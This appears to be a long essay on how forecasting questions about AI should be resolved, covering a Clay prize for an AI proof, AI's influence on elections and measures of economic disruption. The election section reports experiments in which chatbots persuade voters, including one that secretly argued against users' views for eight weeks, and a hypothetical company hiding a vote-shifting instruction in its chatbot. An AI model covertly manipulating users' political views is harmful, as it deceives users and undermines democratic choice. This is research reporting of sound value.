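The Clay Mathematics Institute's process has many strengths as a way to award a prize. Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not who deserves credit for it. Under its rules, the institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends on earlier insights, and it can recommend including the person who had them in the award. Assigning credit takes time in cases like the dispute over Navier-Stokes.

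A correct proof can also leave mathematicians with little new understanding. The Fields medalist James Maynard, quoted in 科学网, is inclined to believe the Riemann proof but thinks its ideas will take time to understand. A post about the Navier-Stokes papers on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes Lean as a "time-stamp", a way to claim a theorem before writing a proof that people can follow. If the Clay Institute awarded the prize for the Lean proof alone, there would be one less reason to write the readable version.

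Forecasters get something from the slow rule as well. The conditions are public, and no AI company can meet them with a press release.

The rule is, however, a poor measure of AI progress. It adds at least two years to every date, and the rest of the delay depends on how long people take to read the proof. If AI systems produce longer and stranger proofs as they get better at mathematics, the wait could grow. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann argument enormously, perhaps immediately, which would shorten the wait. But the date of the award would then depend on how quickly a person or an AI simplified it.

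A refusal would also be nearly impossible to interpret. The Clay Institute can withhold a prize because it can't decide whether the solution is correct, who should get the credit, or whether an award is appropriate. It gives no explanation, and its deliberations normally stay private for 50 years. Its rules provide for prizes to one person or to several solvers or their heirs, but the Navier-Stokes paper's listed author is a company. If that prize is never awarded, the reason may be unrelated to what the AI achieved.

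LEAP could have kept the Clay Institute as its judge and still learned about AI by borrowing Manifold's rule on dates. It would then have asked whether somebody would release a solution by the end of 2027, and allowed several more years for the Clay Institute to recognize it. Under that rule, Mayland could not have answered 2% just by reading the resolution criteria.

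## How would anyone show that AI influenced an election?

A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line, but nothing comparable exists for an election. Ballots are secret, voters often don't know what changed their minds, and nobody can rerun the vote without AI. "AI influenced the election" can also mean at least seven things:

- AI-made content reached voters.
- AI changed voters' opinions.
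- AI changed who turned out to vote.
- AI changed who won.
- AI damaged trust in the result.
- AI was an issue that voters cared about.
- AI companies or their executives paid for campaigns.

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a voice like Joe Biden's told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Michigan Public (2024) identifies the voice as a deepfake, a realistic imitation made with AI. The call reached voters and was meant to lower turnout, but those facts aren't enough to determine how many people stayed home because of it.

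### What have forecasters been asked?

Many election questions ask whether AI content will appear, so the answer depends on who reports it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate* required only that Meta, the owner of Facebook, indicate that a large language model "may have been used" in an influence operation, a covert campaign to manipulate public debate. The final forecast was 16%, and the question resolved no. Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) asked about operations aimed at the 2024 US presidential election. The community forecast was 66%, and that question also resolved no.

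Other companies did report such operations. Microsoft (2024) observed Russian actors using generative AI in their election campaigns, including a deepfake of Kamala Harris that drew little engagement. OpenAI disrupted several election-related campaigns that had used its tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024). Forecasters who correctly expected foreign governments to use AI still lost points because Meta didn't make the required claim. By September 2026, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had a section on "AI-Enabled Influence Operations". If RAND asked its question about the 2026 reports, the answer would almost certainly be yes, but that wouldn't show whether the operations changed any votes.

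The New Hampshire call was the best-known AI incident of the US campaign, but it did not meet the criteria of two Manifold questions. *AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt* required one party to use a fake recording as evidence of an opponent's wrongdoing. The fake Biden said nothing scandalous, and the question resolved no. *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* required a fake that reached at least 100,000 voters, and the call reached at most 25,000. Looser criteria can give the opposite result. Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) required only that a damaging deepfake of any kind make a major front page. It closed at 75% and resolved yes.

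Few forecasting questions have asked whether AI changed an election result. Manifold's *Will there be evidence by the end of 2024 of AI having* required three things: a credible report of significant influence, confirmation by election authorities or independent observers, and an effect large enough to have "altered the outcome". Traders gave it a 21% chance in December 2024. The question's creator was sure that AI would influence elections but wondered how long the evidence would take. A trader objected that election authorities check the count and don't generally comment on why people voted the way they did. According to another comment, a credible study can take up to a year, so research on an election in late 2024 would miss the deadline. The 21% is therefore a poor measure of how likely traders thought AI was to change a result.

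Two Metaculus questions concern trust in elections. *Will the 2024 US presidential election also be considered fraudulent* (2020) closed at 56% and resolved no. Much depended on which party lost, and the question did not involve AI. *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) required the politician to blame a deepfake. The community forecast was 1%, and nobody in a G20 country made the claim in time. Losing candidates have a reason to blame a deepfake whether or not one changed the result, so a yes would have been better evidence of distrust than of AI's effect on the election.

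Prediction markets have added many election questions, but none about causes. According to ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), 55% of markets on the 2026 congressional races were about who would win, down from 92% in 2024. The rest covered matters such as turnout, margins and endorsements, which a judge can settle from official counts and public statements.

### AI as an issue and a source of money

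Questions about AI as a campaign issue don't require proof that AI affected voters, but they still need criteria. Manifold's *Will AI be a major topic during the 2024 presidential debates* used counts of the moderators' questions and the candidates' mentions of AI. It resolved no. Manifold's *AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms* depends on the opinion of Rob Toews, the Forbes columnist who made the prediction. In March 2026 traders gave it a 63% chance, while one complained that it had "no criteria for falsification".

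Another trader on that market pointed out that super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, had raised more than $175 million to fight over AI policy. Campaign filings can settle a question about how much was spent, but not about what the money achieved. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the AI news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not seemed to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly, so their spending would have been a misleading measure of their influence.

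### What evidence did the 2024 elections leave?

Reviews of the US election found a lot of AI content but no sign that it changed the result. Abundance Institute's *Part V* drew on about 42 weeks of data and found no evidence that generative AI had harmed the process or the outcome. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* concluded that the expected avalanche of AI misinformation never came. Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes*, which covers elections around the world, offers the explanation that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but doesn't make it cheaper to get people to see it, which is the hard part.

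All of this evidence concerns content that researchers can find. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* covers 187,778 posts with images on X, Bluesky and Reddit, where harmful deepfakes got only 0.12% of views. But DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) reports that a fake video of Prime Minister Mark Carney announcing new vehicle rules reached millions on those two platforms. A study of still images would miss that video, though its millions of views don't show that anyone voted differently.

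Slovakia's September 2023 election is often cited as a case where AI mattered. Days before the vote, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss rigging the election. The party finished about five points behind the winner. The Munich Security Conference attributes the audio to AI but calls its role in the result uncertain. To cost the party first place, the recording would have had to switch about one voter in 40 from Progressive Slovakia to the winning party. That is possible, but the party's surprising defeat soon after the recording appeared isn't evidence that the recording caused it.

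On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, after the little-known candidate Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly come first. The judges objected to undeclared campaign funding and opaque and unlawful use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. Declassified intelligence documents had described a coordinated TikTok campaign using paid influencers. The court did not identify a deepfake or chatbot that had changed votes, or estimate how many votes AI had changed.

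Romania would be a hard case for the Manifold question about an altered outcome. A senior court named AI in a ruling that changed the course of the election. Someone resolving the question could reasonably answer yes on those grounds, or no because nobody had shown that AI changed the vote.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

Experiments can show an effect on opinion because researchers randomly assign people to chatbots. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), voters in three countries chatted with an AI that supported one of two leading candidates. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested arguments on British political issues. Its experiments involved nearly 77,000 people and 19 models (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*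 (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters.

In these studies, people had a conversation that researchers had designed to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

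| Experiment | Outcome | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US 2024 | Stated vote for president | 2 to 3 |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada 2025 | Stated vote | 8 to 10 |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland 2025 | Stated vote for president | 6 to 9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a UK policy, on a 100-point scale | 13 to 14 |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | Support for a basic income of $1,500 a month | 21 |
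| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth | Support for a basic income of $1,500 a month | 1 |

The open conversations changed people's views on policies much more than their choice between Harris and Donald Trump, about whom most Americans had already made up their minds. Lin and colleagues also compare people whose AI supported one candidate with people whose AI supported the other, which makes the effect look larger. Between the start and end of the chat, the share of US participants who would vote for the AI's candidate rose by only 2.1 points when the AI supported Harris and 1.4 points when it supported Trump.

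The stealth chatbot had few chances to persuade. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject. When the subject came up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over people came largely from the number of factual claims it could make. When they limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than the debaters they had coached.

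Chatbots have few opportunities to persuade people about an election. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote.

Effects on turnout are less clear. In the US, chatting with an AI that supported their candidate raised people's stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points, but in Canada there was no significant effect overall. People's actions can also differ from what they say. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a real petition, but the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures.

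Much of the effect also fades. About a third of the change that Lin and colleagues measured lasted more than a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, an effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9.

### Could an effect this small change the winner?

Biden's victory in 2020 rested on about 44,000 votes in three states, as Hetzner (2024), in *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*, points out. Nearly 12 million people voted in those states. Suppose that a campaign uses chatbots to help one candidate in a similar election. The number of votes it changes is

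voters × share reached × persuasion effect × persistence

Suppose a conversation persuades 2% of the people it reaches to switch from the rival candidate, and a third of those who switch still hold that preference on election day. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

| Share of voters reached | Switch at first | Still switched on election day | Change in margin |
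|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 24,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 30% | 72,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 |

Reaching 30% of voters would be enough to overturn a margin of 44,000, if the voters who switched lived in the right states. But it would be very hard to persuade that many people to have a political conversation with a chatbot. If the conversations happened ten months before the vote and only a seventh of the effect lasted, the 10% campaign would change the margin by about 7,000. If the rival ran an equally effective campaign, the two effects would roughly cancel.

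A chatbot company could reach far more people. If half the voters used its product and a hidden instruction moved 1% of them, as in the stealth experiment, the margin would change by 120,000 votes. This probably overstates the danger, because the 95% confidence interval for the experiment's estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a more polarized issue. They still think effects of this size could matter in a close election.

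Such an effect would be much harder to prove than to produce. In the 10% row, AI changes one vote in 1,500. Suppose researchers could randomly assign voters to live with or without the campaign, and could measure votes as precisely as Velez and colleagues measured support for basic income. They would need more than 8 million participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if they knew exactly whom the chatbots would reach, they would need about 84,000.

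In a real election, nobody randomly assigns voters to discuss politics with chatbots, and the people who do so probably differ from other voters to begin with. AI is most likely to change the winner when the race is very close, but an effect large enough to decide such a race can be far too small to detect. A poll of 1,000 people, for example, has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

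### Four ways to settle the question

Judges could use any of four types of evidence, each with its own typical errors.

| Criterion | Likely false yes | Likely false no |
|---|---|---|
| Number of documented incidents | Many fakes that few people saw or believed | Private chatbot conversations that nobody reports |
| Official finding | A ruling that names AI without showing that it changed votes | Authorities that only check the count, or report too late |
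| Panel's judgement | Experts blame AI for a surprising result with other causes | Experts demand proof that a close race cannot provide |
| Estimated vote shift above a threshold | A model that assumes everyone had an openly persuasive conversation | A real shift too small to distinguish from zero |

Incident counts depend heavily on the rules for counting. The Knight review covers 78 deepfakes from elections worldwide, while *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, by Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, collected 231 around the US election alone. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images* counts several fakes with the same story as one incident and requires credible reporting. A forecasting question with a threshold of 100 incidents could therefore resolve yes with one dataset and no with another.

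A database may also label something as harm on thin evidence. The OECD's incident monitor includes an entry, *AI-Generated Deepfakes Undermine Election Integrity Worldwide* (2024), whose conclusion that deepfakes had "directly led to harm" is based on a news article. The page has a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but someone resolving a forecasting question in a hurry could easily mistake it for an official finding.

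An estimated vote shift comes closest to what most people want to know, but the answer can depend on the assumptions behind it. Applying the 21 points from the open conversation to everyone who uses a chatbot would make the effect 21 times as large as the stealth result. The criteria should therefore require an estimate based on ordinary use and allow a range. A panel is the best of the four for deciding whether AI changed the winner, because it can consider the margin, the reach of the campaign and the experiments together.

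### Is the danger exaggerated or hidden?

Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is nowhere near skewing election results, and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. The 2024 evidence supports this view, at least for deepfakes. The stealth experiment supports it for chatbots, since even a company that controlled the chatbot struggled to change people's minds without their noticing. Users rated the stealth version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

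The opposing view is that researchers have been looking for influence in the wrong places. An article in the AI Incident Database concludes that foreign campaigns had no measurable results in the 2024 US elections, but warns that researchers may have missed the most sophisticated ones. AI-run accounts can maintain separate personalities for months and vary what they write, which makes it harder to recognize them as one campaign. Velez and colleagues answer part of this objection. A chatbot that secretly favors one side must show that bias in its replies, so outsiders can catch it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers.

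AI's effect on votes has probably been much smaller than people feared before 2024, but existing methods would miss an effect large enough to decide a very close race. The lack of evidence for an effect is a strong reason to doubt that AI shifted a result by several points, but almost no reason to rule out a shift of a tenth of a point.

### Questions to ask instead

For the US presidential election on 7 November 2028, a set of narrower questions would be more useful than one about "influence".

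| Subject | Draft question |
|---|---|
| Reach | Will Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI report by 30 June 2029 that a covert operation reached at least 1 million US accounts with AI-made content about the election? |
| Opinion | By how many percentage points will a persuasive chatbot change stated presidential vote choice in ordinary use? Use the main estimate from the largest preregistered, randomized field experiment run during the 2028 campaign and published by 31 December 2029. Annul if none has at least 3,000 US voters. |
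| Turnout | In the same experiment, by how many points will the chatbot change turnout, according to official voter records? Annul if the researchers do not check the records. |
| Closeness | Rank the states the winner carries from the largest percentage margin to the smallest. Will the margin be under 0.5 points in the state that brings the winner to 270 electoral votes? |
| Winner | Will at least four of five election researchers, named before the vote, judge by 31 December 2029 that another candidate would probably have won without AI-made content and AI persuasion? |
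| Trust | Will the losing Democratic or Republican candidate say publicly by 20 January 2029 that AI changed the result? |
| Issue | In Gallup's last poll on the subject before the election, will at least 5% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem? |
| Money | Will super PACs that received most of their money from AI companies, their executives or their investors report spending more than $300 million on the 2028 federal elections? Use filings with the Federal Election Commission up to 31 January 2029. |

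The opinion question takes a numeric answer because a yes-or-no version would treat an effect of 0.9 points the same as no effect. It is annulled if nobody runs a suitable experiment, so that missing research isn't counted as zero effect. Turnout is easier to verify than vote choice because US states record who voted but not how they voted.

The panel will probably answer no to the question about the winner even if AI did decide the election, so forecasts on that question will be low. The questions about opinion and closeness help readers interpret that answer. If the experiment finds an effect of one point, AI could plausibly have changed the winner if the decisive state's margin is 0.1 points, but almost certainly did not if the margin is six points.

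## Which measures count as economic disruption?

Researchers have too little evidence about AI's effect on elections, but they have plenty about the economy. Statistical agencies publish figures on output, jobs and business every month, and banks and pollsters add their own. The trouble is that these figures can give opposite answers when someone asks whether AI has disrupted the economy. These are the main candidates for the United States:

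| Measure | What it captures | When it arrives | Later changes | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Change in the value of everything the economy produces | About a month after each quarter | Two more estimates within two months, then yearly revisions | None |
| Unemployment | People without a job who are looking for one | Early the next month | Small yearly updates to the seasonal adjustment | None |
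| Young workers in exposed jobs | Employment in occupations whose tasks AI can do, compared with other occupations | When researchers publish, often a year late | Each new version of a study | Inferred from the comparison |
| Work hours assisted by AI | How much of their working time people spend using AI | A few months after each quarter | Researchers have revised past figures | Shows use, not effects |
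| Business adoption | Share of firms that use AI at all | Every two weeks | New question wording in November 2025 | Shows use, not effects |
| Share of labor automated | Human hours no longer needed for the same output | No agency publishes it | Depends on the study | Depends on the definition |

Unemployment figures are published quickly, but unemployment may respond slowly to AI. Companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, according to Goldman Sachs research described in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they do so again, AI's effect on unemployment will show up during a recession, when it is hardest to separate from other causes.

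### How many Americans use AI at work?

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Businesses report lower use, with the Census Bureau's latest figure at 25.0% of US establishments (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

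A question about whether "most" Americans use AI at work would therefore resolve yes on Gallup's broadest measure and no on all the others. The 53% on the broadest measure counts someone who tries a chatbot every few months the same as someone who uses one all day.

Part of the gap between AI adoption rates for workers and for businesses comes from company size. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares surveys from late 2025 that put adoption at 18% of firms and 41% of workers. A third survey found that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of workers. If all of these firms used AI and no smaller firm did, fewer than 1% of firms would have adopted it, but more than half of workers would be employed at a firm that had.

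Surveys of workers also produce different estimates. A Federal Reserve household survey in October 2025 found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job (The Washington Times, 2026). The survey behind Allen's 41% took place a month later. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) gives Gallup's figure for the same quarter as 46%, which covers any kind of AI.

### A new question at the Census Bureau

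The Census Bureau's business survey originally asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau changed this to "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows measured adoption rising from about 10% to 17% when the wording changed. Allen's figures show that it more than doubled in manufacturing.

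A forecaster asked in mid-2025 whether the Census figure would pass 15% by the end of the year could have predicted AI adoption perfectly and still answered wrong, because the survey's wording changed. The series has kept rising since. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. The figure has risen by about 15 points since October 2025, and roughly 7 of those points came from the new wording.

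Even the Census Bureau's new question may miss a lot of AI use. European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask whether they use any of them. The St. Louis Fed economists used European data to estimate US adoption for any purpose in early 2025 at 34%, twice what the Census Bureau found with its new wording later that year. They note that several early papers took the low Census figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

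### Eighteen percent of work hours

LEAP's third survey asked a question about how much people use AI. Panelists forecast the percentage of US work hours that a study would estimate to be "assisted by generative AI" on 31 December of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Murphy and colleagues set these rules:

- The answer comes from a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study based on the Real-Time Population Survey, in which workers report their own AI use.
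- If there is no new edition, the Forecasting Research Institute picks a similar national survey.
- If the study gives a range, the average of its two ends is the answer.
- If no acceptable study exists, LEAP's panelists estimate the current figure themselves.

The researchers told panelists that the study had found a range of 1.3% to 5.4%. They also gave a September 2024 baseline of 2.0%, which they described as the average of that range, but the average is 3.35%. The 2.0% came from an earlier version of the study. A later version changed the range again, to 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%, as their baseline. The published article, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, gives a range of 1% to 7%.

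The range is wide because workers choose from broad categories, as FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains. They say whether they used AI on one workday, more than one, or every workday, and whether they used it for under 15 minutes a day, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or longer. Someone with a 40-hour, five-day week who answers "more than one" and "15 minutes to an hour" used AI for between half an hour (two days at 15 minutes) and four hours (four days at an hour), which is 1.25% to 10% of the week. The midpoint is 5.6%, but surveying more workers would not show whether it is right.

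The median expert forecast was 18% for 2030, and the median public forecast was 10%. With the right baseline, the experts might have given a different forecast, depending on how they arrived at 18%.

| How a panelist got from 2% to 18% | The same reasoning from 4.1% |
|---|---|
| AI use will grow ninefold | 37% |
| AI use will rise by 16 points | 20% |
| 18% seems a plausible level, whatever it is today | 18% |

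The low baseline may also have anchored panelists to lower forecasts. Nobody can recover the intended forecast from the published median, though the panelists' written explanations might show which kind of reasoning was most common.

The error also affects the scores, most clearly for the end of 2025. A panelist who expected AI use to double from the stated baseline of 2% would have answered 4%. But the corrected share was already 4.1% in 2024, so if AI use had then stayed flat, that panelist would have been almost exactly right.

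The share in fact grew from 4.1% in about the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. It will reach roughly 12% by the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each quarter, or roughly 19% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. The experts' forecast of 18% is therefore close to what steady percentage growth would produce, although they believed they were predicting ninefold growth.

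A more basic problem is that the measure can fall as AI becomes more capable. Suppose people work 100 hours, 20 of them with AI's help. If AI then learns to do those 20 hours of work by itself, people work the other 80 hours without its help, and the share of AI-assisted hours drops from 20% to zero.

### What counts as investment?

The same LEAP survey asked for forecasts of global private investment in AI in 2027 and 2030, as reported by the data site Our World in Data. The median expert expected it to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. But the series only covers private investment in startups that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Our World in Data warns that the series may not fully capture investment by publicly traded companies, companies' own research, government spending, data centers or chip manufacturing.

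Most AI investment falls into these gaps. Lichtenberg reports that AI-related capital spending by companies worldwide will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, several times the experts' forecast for 2030. The two figures are compatible because Microsoft could build a $10 billion data center without adding anything to the startup series. If AI companies sell shares to the public instead of raising money privately, the series could fall even during an investment boom.

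The criteria also link to two different charts. The question refers to a chart of private investment, but the resolution source links to a chart of corporate investment by type. A careful judge would use the private figure because the written rule names it, but question writers should check every link before asking people to forecast.

### What do economists expect?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, as well as AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, to forecast the US economy. The economists' median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% a year for both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. Government and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% in the medium run.

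Participants also forecast outcomes assuming "rapid" AI progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents and paralegals. The scenario describes what AI can do but not how widely people use it. The GDP figures below are from Karger and colleagues, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists the others.

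| Economists' medians, assuming rapid progress | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |

In the 2050 scenario, the unemployment rate misses most of the fall in employment, because people who stop looking for work leave the labor force and no longer count as unemployed. In 2025, 62.6% of adults were in the labor force and 4% of those were unemployed, so about 60% of adults had jobs. In the scenario, participation is 55% and unemployment is 6%, so about 52% have jobs. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in participation to AI, equivalent to around 10 million jobs. Yet a question on whether unemployment would reach 10%, the bottom of a range that Amodei suggested in 2025, would resolve no.

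GDP growth is not much better at revealing rapid progress. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual uncertainty, the middle 80% of outcomes for 2030 ran from 1.2% to 6.4% in the rapid scenario and from 0.7% to 4.6% overall. By the economists' estimates, a threshold of 6.4% would therefore miss nine in ten cases of rapid progress. A threshold of 3% would catch more of them, but growth could also reach 3% in a good year without rapid progress.

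Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economy came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do, rather than of how fast AI would improve. The conditional forecasts could help settle this, but only if the condition is met. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, so by their own estimate, nobody will probably ever be able to check their forecasts for it.

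### Questions about explosive growth

Some economists think AI could raise growth far above anything in the table. In a 2024 review cited by Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labor. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 3% chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2100.

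If superforecasters accepted the 50%, their overall forecast of 3% implies that they gave such AI a 6% chance or less. It seems unlikely that they put it so low, since LEAP's superforecasters later gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would recognize AGI before 2100, although that definition covers only non-physical work. The groups probably disagree about how AI would affect growth, as Karger and colleagues' result would suggest.

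The XPT's rule of comparing output with its previous record is a good one. An economy that shrinks by 20% has to grow by 25% to return to its earlier size, and a question about annual growth would count that recovery as explosive growth. The US economy grew by about 6% in 2021, but output was only about 4% above the 2019 record because it had shrunk during the pandemic.

Karger and colleagues' study provides less information about this extreme because they capped the combined distributions at 10% growth to keep outliers from dominating. Some experts forecast growth well above 10%, so the distributions reflect some expectation of very fast growth but don't show how fast it would be.

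### Why growth and jobs can diverge

Growth can stay ordinary while many people lose their jobs. Suppose AI replaces half the hours worked in occupations that earn 10% of the country's wages, and that wages make up 60% of GDP. The labor saved is worth 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 3% of GDP. Spread over ten years, this adds only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, even if everyone who loses a job finds equally productive work. A rise from 2.0% to 2.3% would be hard to notice in the GDP figures, although AI would have replaced 5% of the country's paid work, measured by wages. If some of those workers never found another job, growth would rise by less and the harm would be greater.

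Growth can also rise before AI replaces many workers, because companies have to build the data centers first. US investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP, according to Lichtenberg. Goldman's economists estimate that construction jobs linked to data centers have grown by 319,000 more than the usual trend since 2022. A question on whether AI will raise GDP could resolve yes because of spending on data center construction and electrical equipment, before anyone knows whether the software running there has made other businesses more productive.

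### Did AI take the jobs?

The simplest way to attribute job losses to AI is to ask employers. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, about 5,000 a month. Their count includes only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and jobs that disappear when someone retires. In June 2026, they used a model to estimate that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs gained.

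The reasons employers give for job cuts can also change quickly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, but 1,265 in October. AI's effect on jobs almost certainly didn't shrink by a factor of 30 in five months. Andy Challenger of the firm has said that even where AI doesn't do the work of the people who leave, the money that paid them goes to AI. An attribution clause should specify whether layoffs made to fund a data center count.

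Researchers compare occupations that AI could affect with others, and their results for young workers vary between studies. A Stanford study from August 2026, reported by Faisal (2026) in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than the comparison would predict. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 Danish study that found a decline like the one in the US, but no strong link to whether employers had adopted AI.

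Here is how each study might settle the question "Has AI reduced employment among young workers?"

| Source | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Stanford | Yes, if a gap between exposed and other jobs is enough |
| Banque de France | Yes if the question counts hiring, no if it counts people employed |
| Statistics Canada | No |
| Danish study | No, if the employer must have adopted AI |

All four could be right, since they cover different countries and measure different things. A 19% gap also doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment stays at 100 in exposed occupations and grows from 100 to 123 in the others, the gap is 19% even though employment hasn't fallen in either group.

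In LEAP's fourth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of new hires at the top 15 tech companies would have no more than a year of experience, which avoided the need to decide whether AI caused any change. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the share had fallen from 15% in 2023 to 7%, and that the median expert expected it to stay near 7% through 2040. Some panelists blamed AI and others blamed the wider economy. Resolving the question will show whose hiring forecasts were accurate, but it won't settle the cause.

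### How much labor has AI automated?

The forecaster Nuño Sempere defines automated labor relative to all the hours people worked in 2023 and what they were meant to produce. The automated share is the fraction of those hours that people would no longer need to work to produce the same output, or a close substitute, in a later year. If work that took 100 hours in 2023 takes 60 in 2035, 40% of it has been automated. Ordering screens at McDonald's count as a substitute for staff, even if they lack a waiter's personal touch.

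The definition's main strength is its fixed starting point. If AI takes over bookkeeping and every bookkeeper becomes a nurse, employment doesn't change, but the definition still counts the lost bookkeeping hours. It also excludes the automation of farming before 2023, which would otherwise already bring the total close to 100%.

The definition doesn't require AI to be the cause. A better harvester or a simpler tax form also reduces the hours needed. If output per hour grows by an unremarkable 2% a year, the economy reaches 15% automation in about eight years and 60% in about 46. One question based on the definition measures how suddenly AI transforms work by the time it takes to get from 15% to 60%. Ordinary progress would take about 38 years, so only a much shorter time would point to AI.

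The definition also leaves open whether "need" refers to what technology makes possible or what employers do. The two could differ for years in a hospital that has to keep human staff by law. Some work also moves to other people instead of disappearing. When a manager types emails that a secretary once took down, a fair count should include the manager's time. Nobody counts the hours McDonald's customers spend doing part of the cashier's work on a screen.

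A judge would need to do a small research project to settle any of this. That effort is reasonable for the measure closest to what many people mean by automation, but the question writer should specify the study before forecasting begins.

### A set of measures to use

No single measure covers output, jobs and use of AI, so an author should ask about several and publish the answers together.

| Subject | Draft question |
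|---|---|
| Output | Will US GDP, adjusted for inflation, exceed its previous annual record by at least 5% in any year from 2027 to 2035? |
| Employment | In any of those years, will the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job average at least 3 points below its 2026 level while GDP sets a record? |
| Young workers | From 2026 to 2030, how much will employment of 22- to 25-year-olds change in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and how much in the rest? Fix the ranking of occupations in 2026. |
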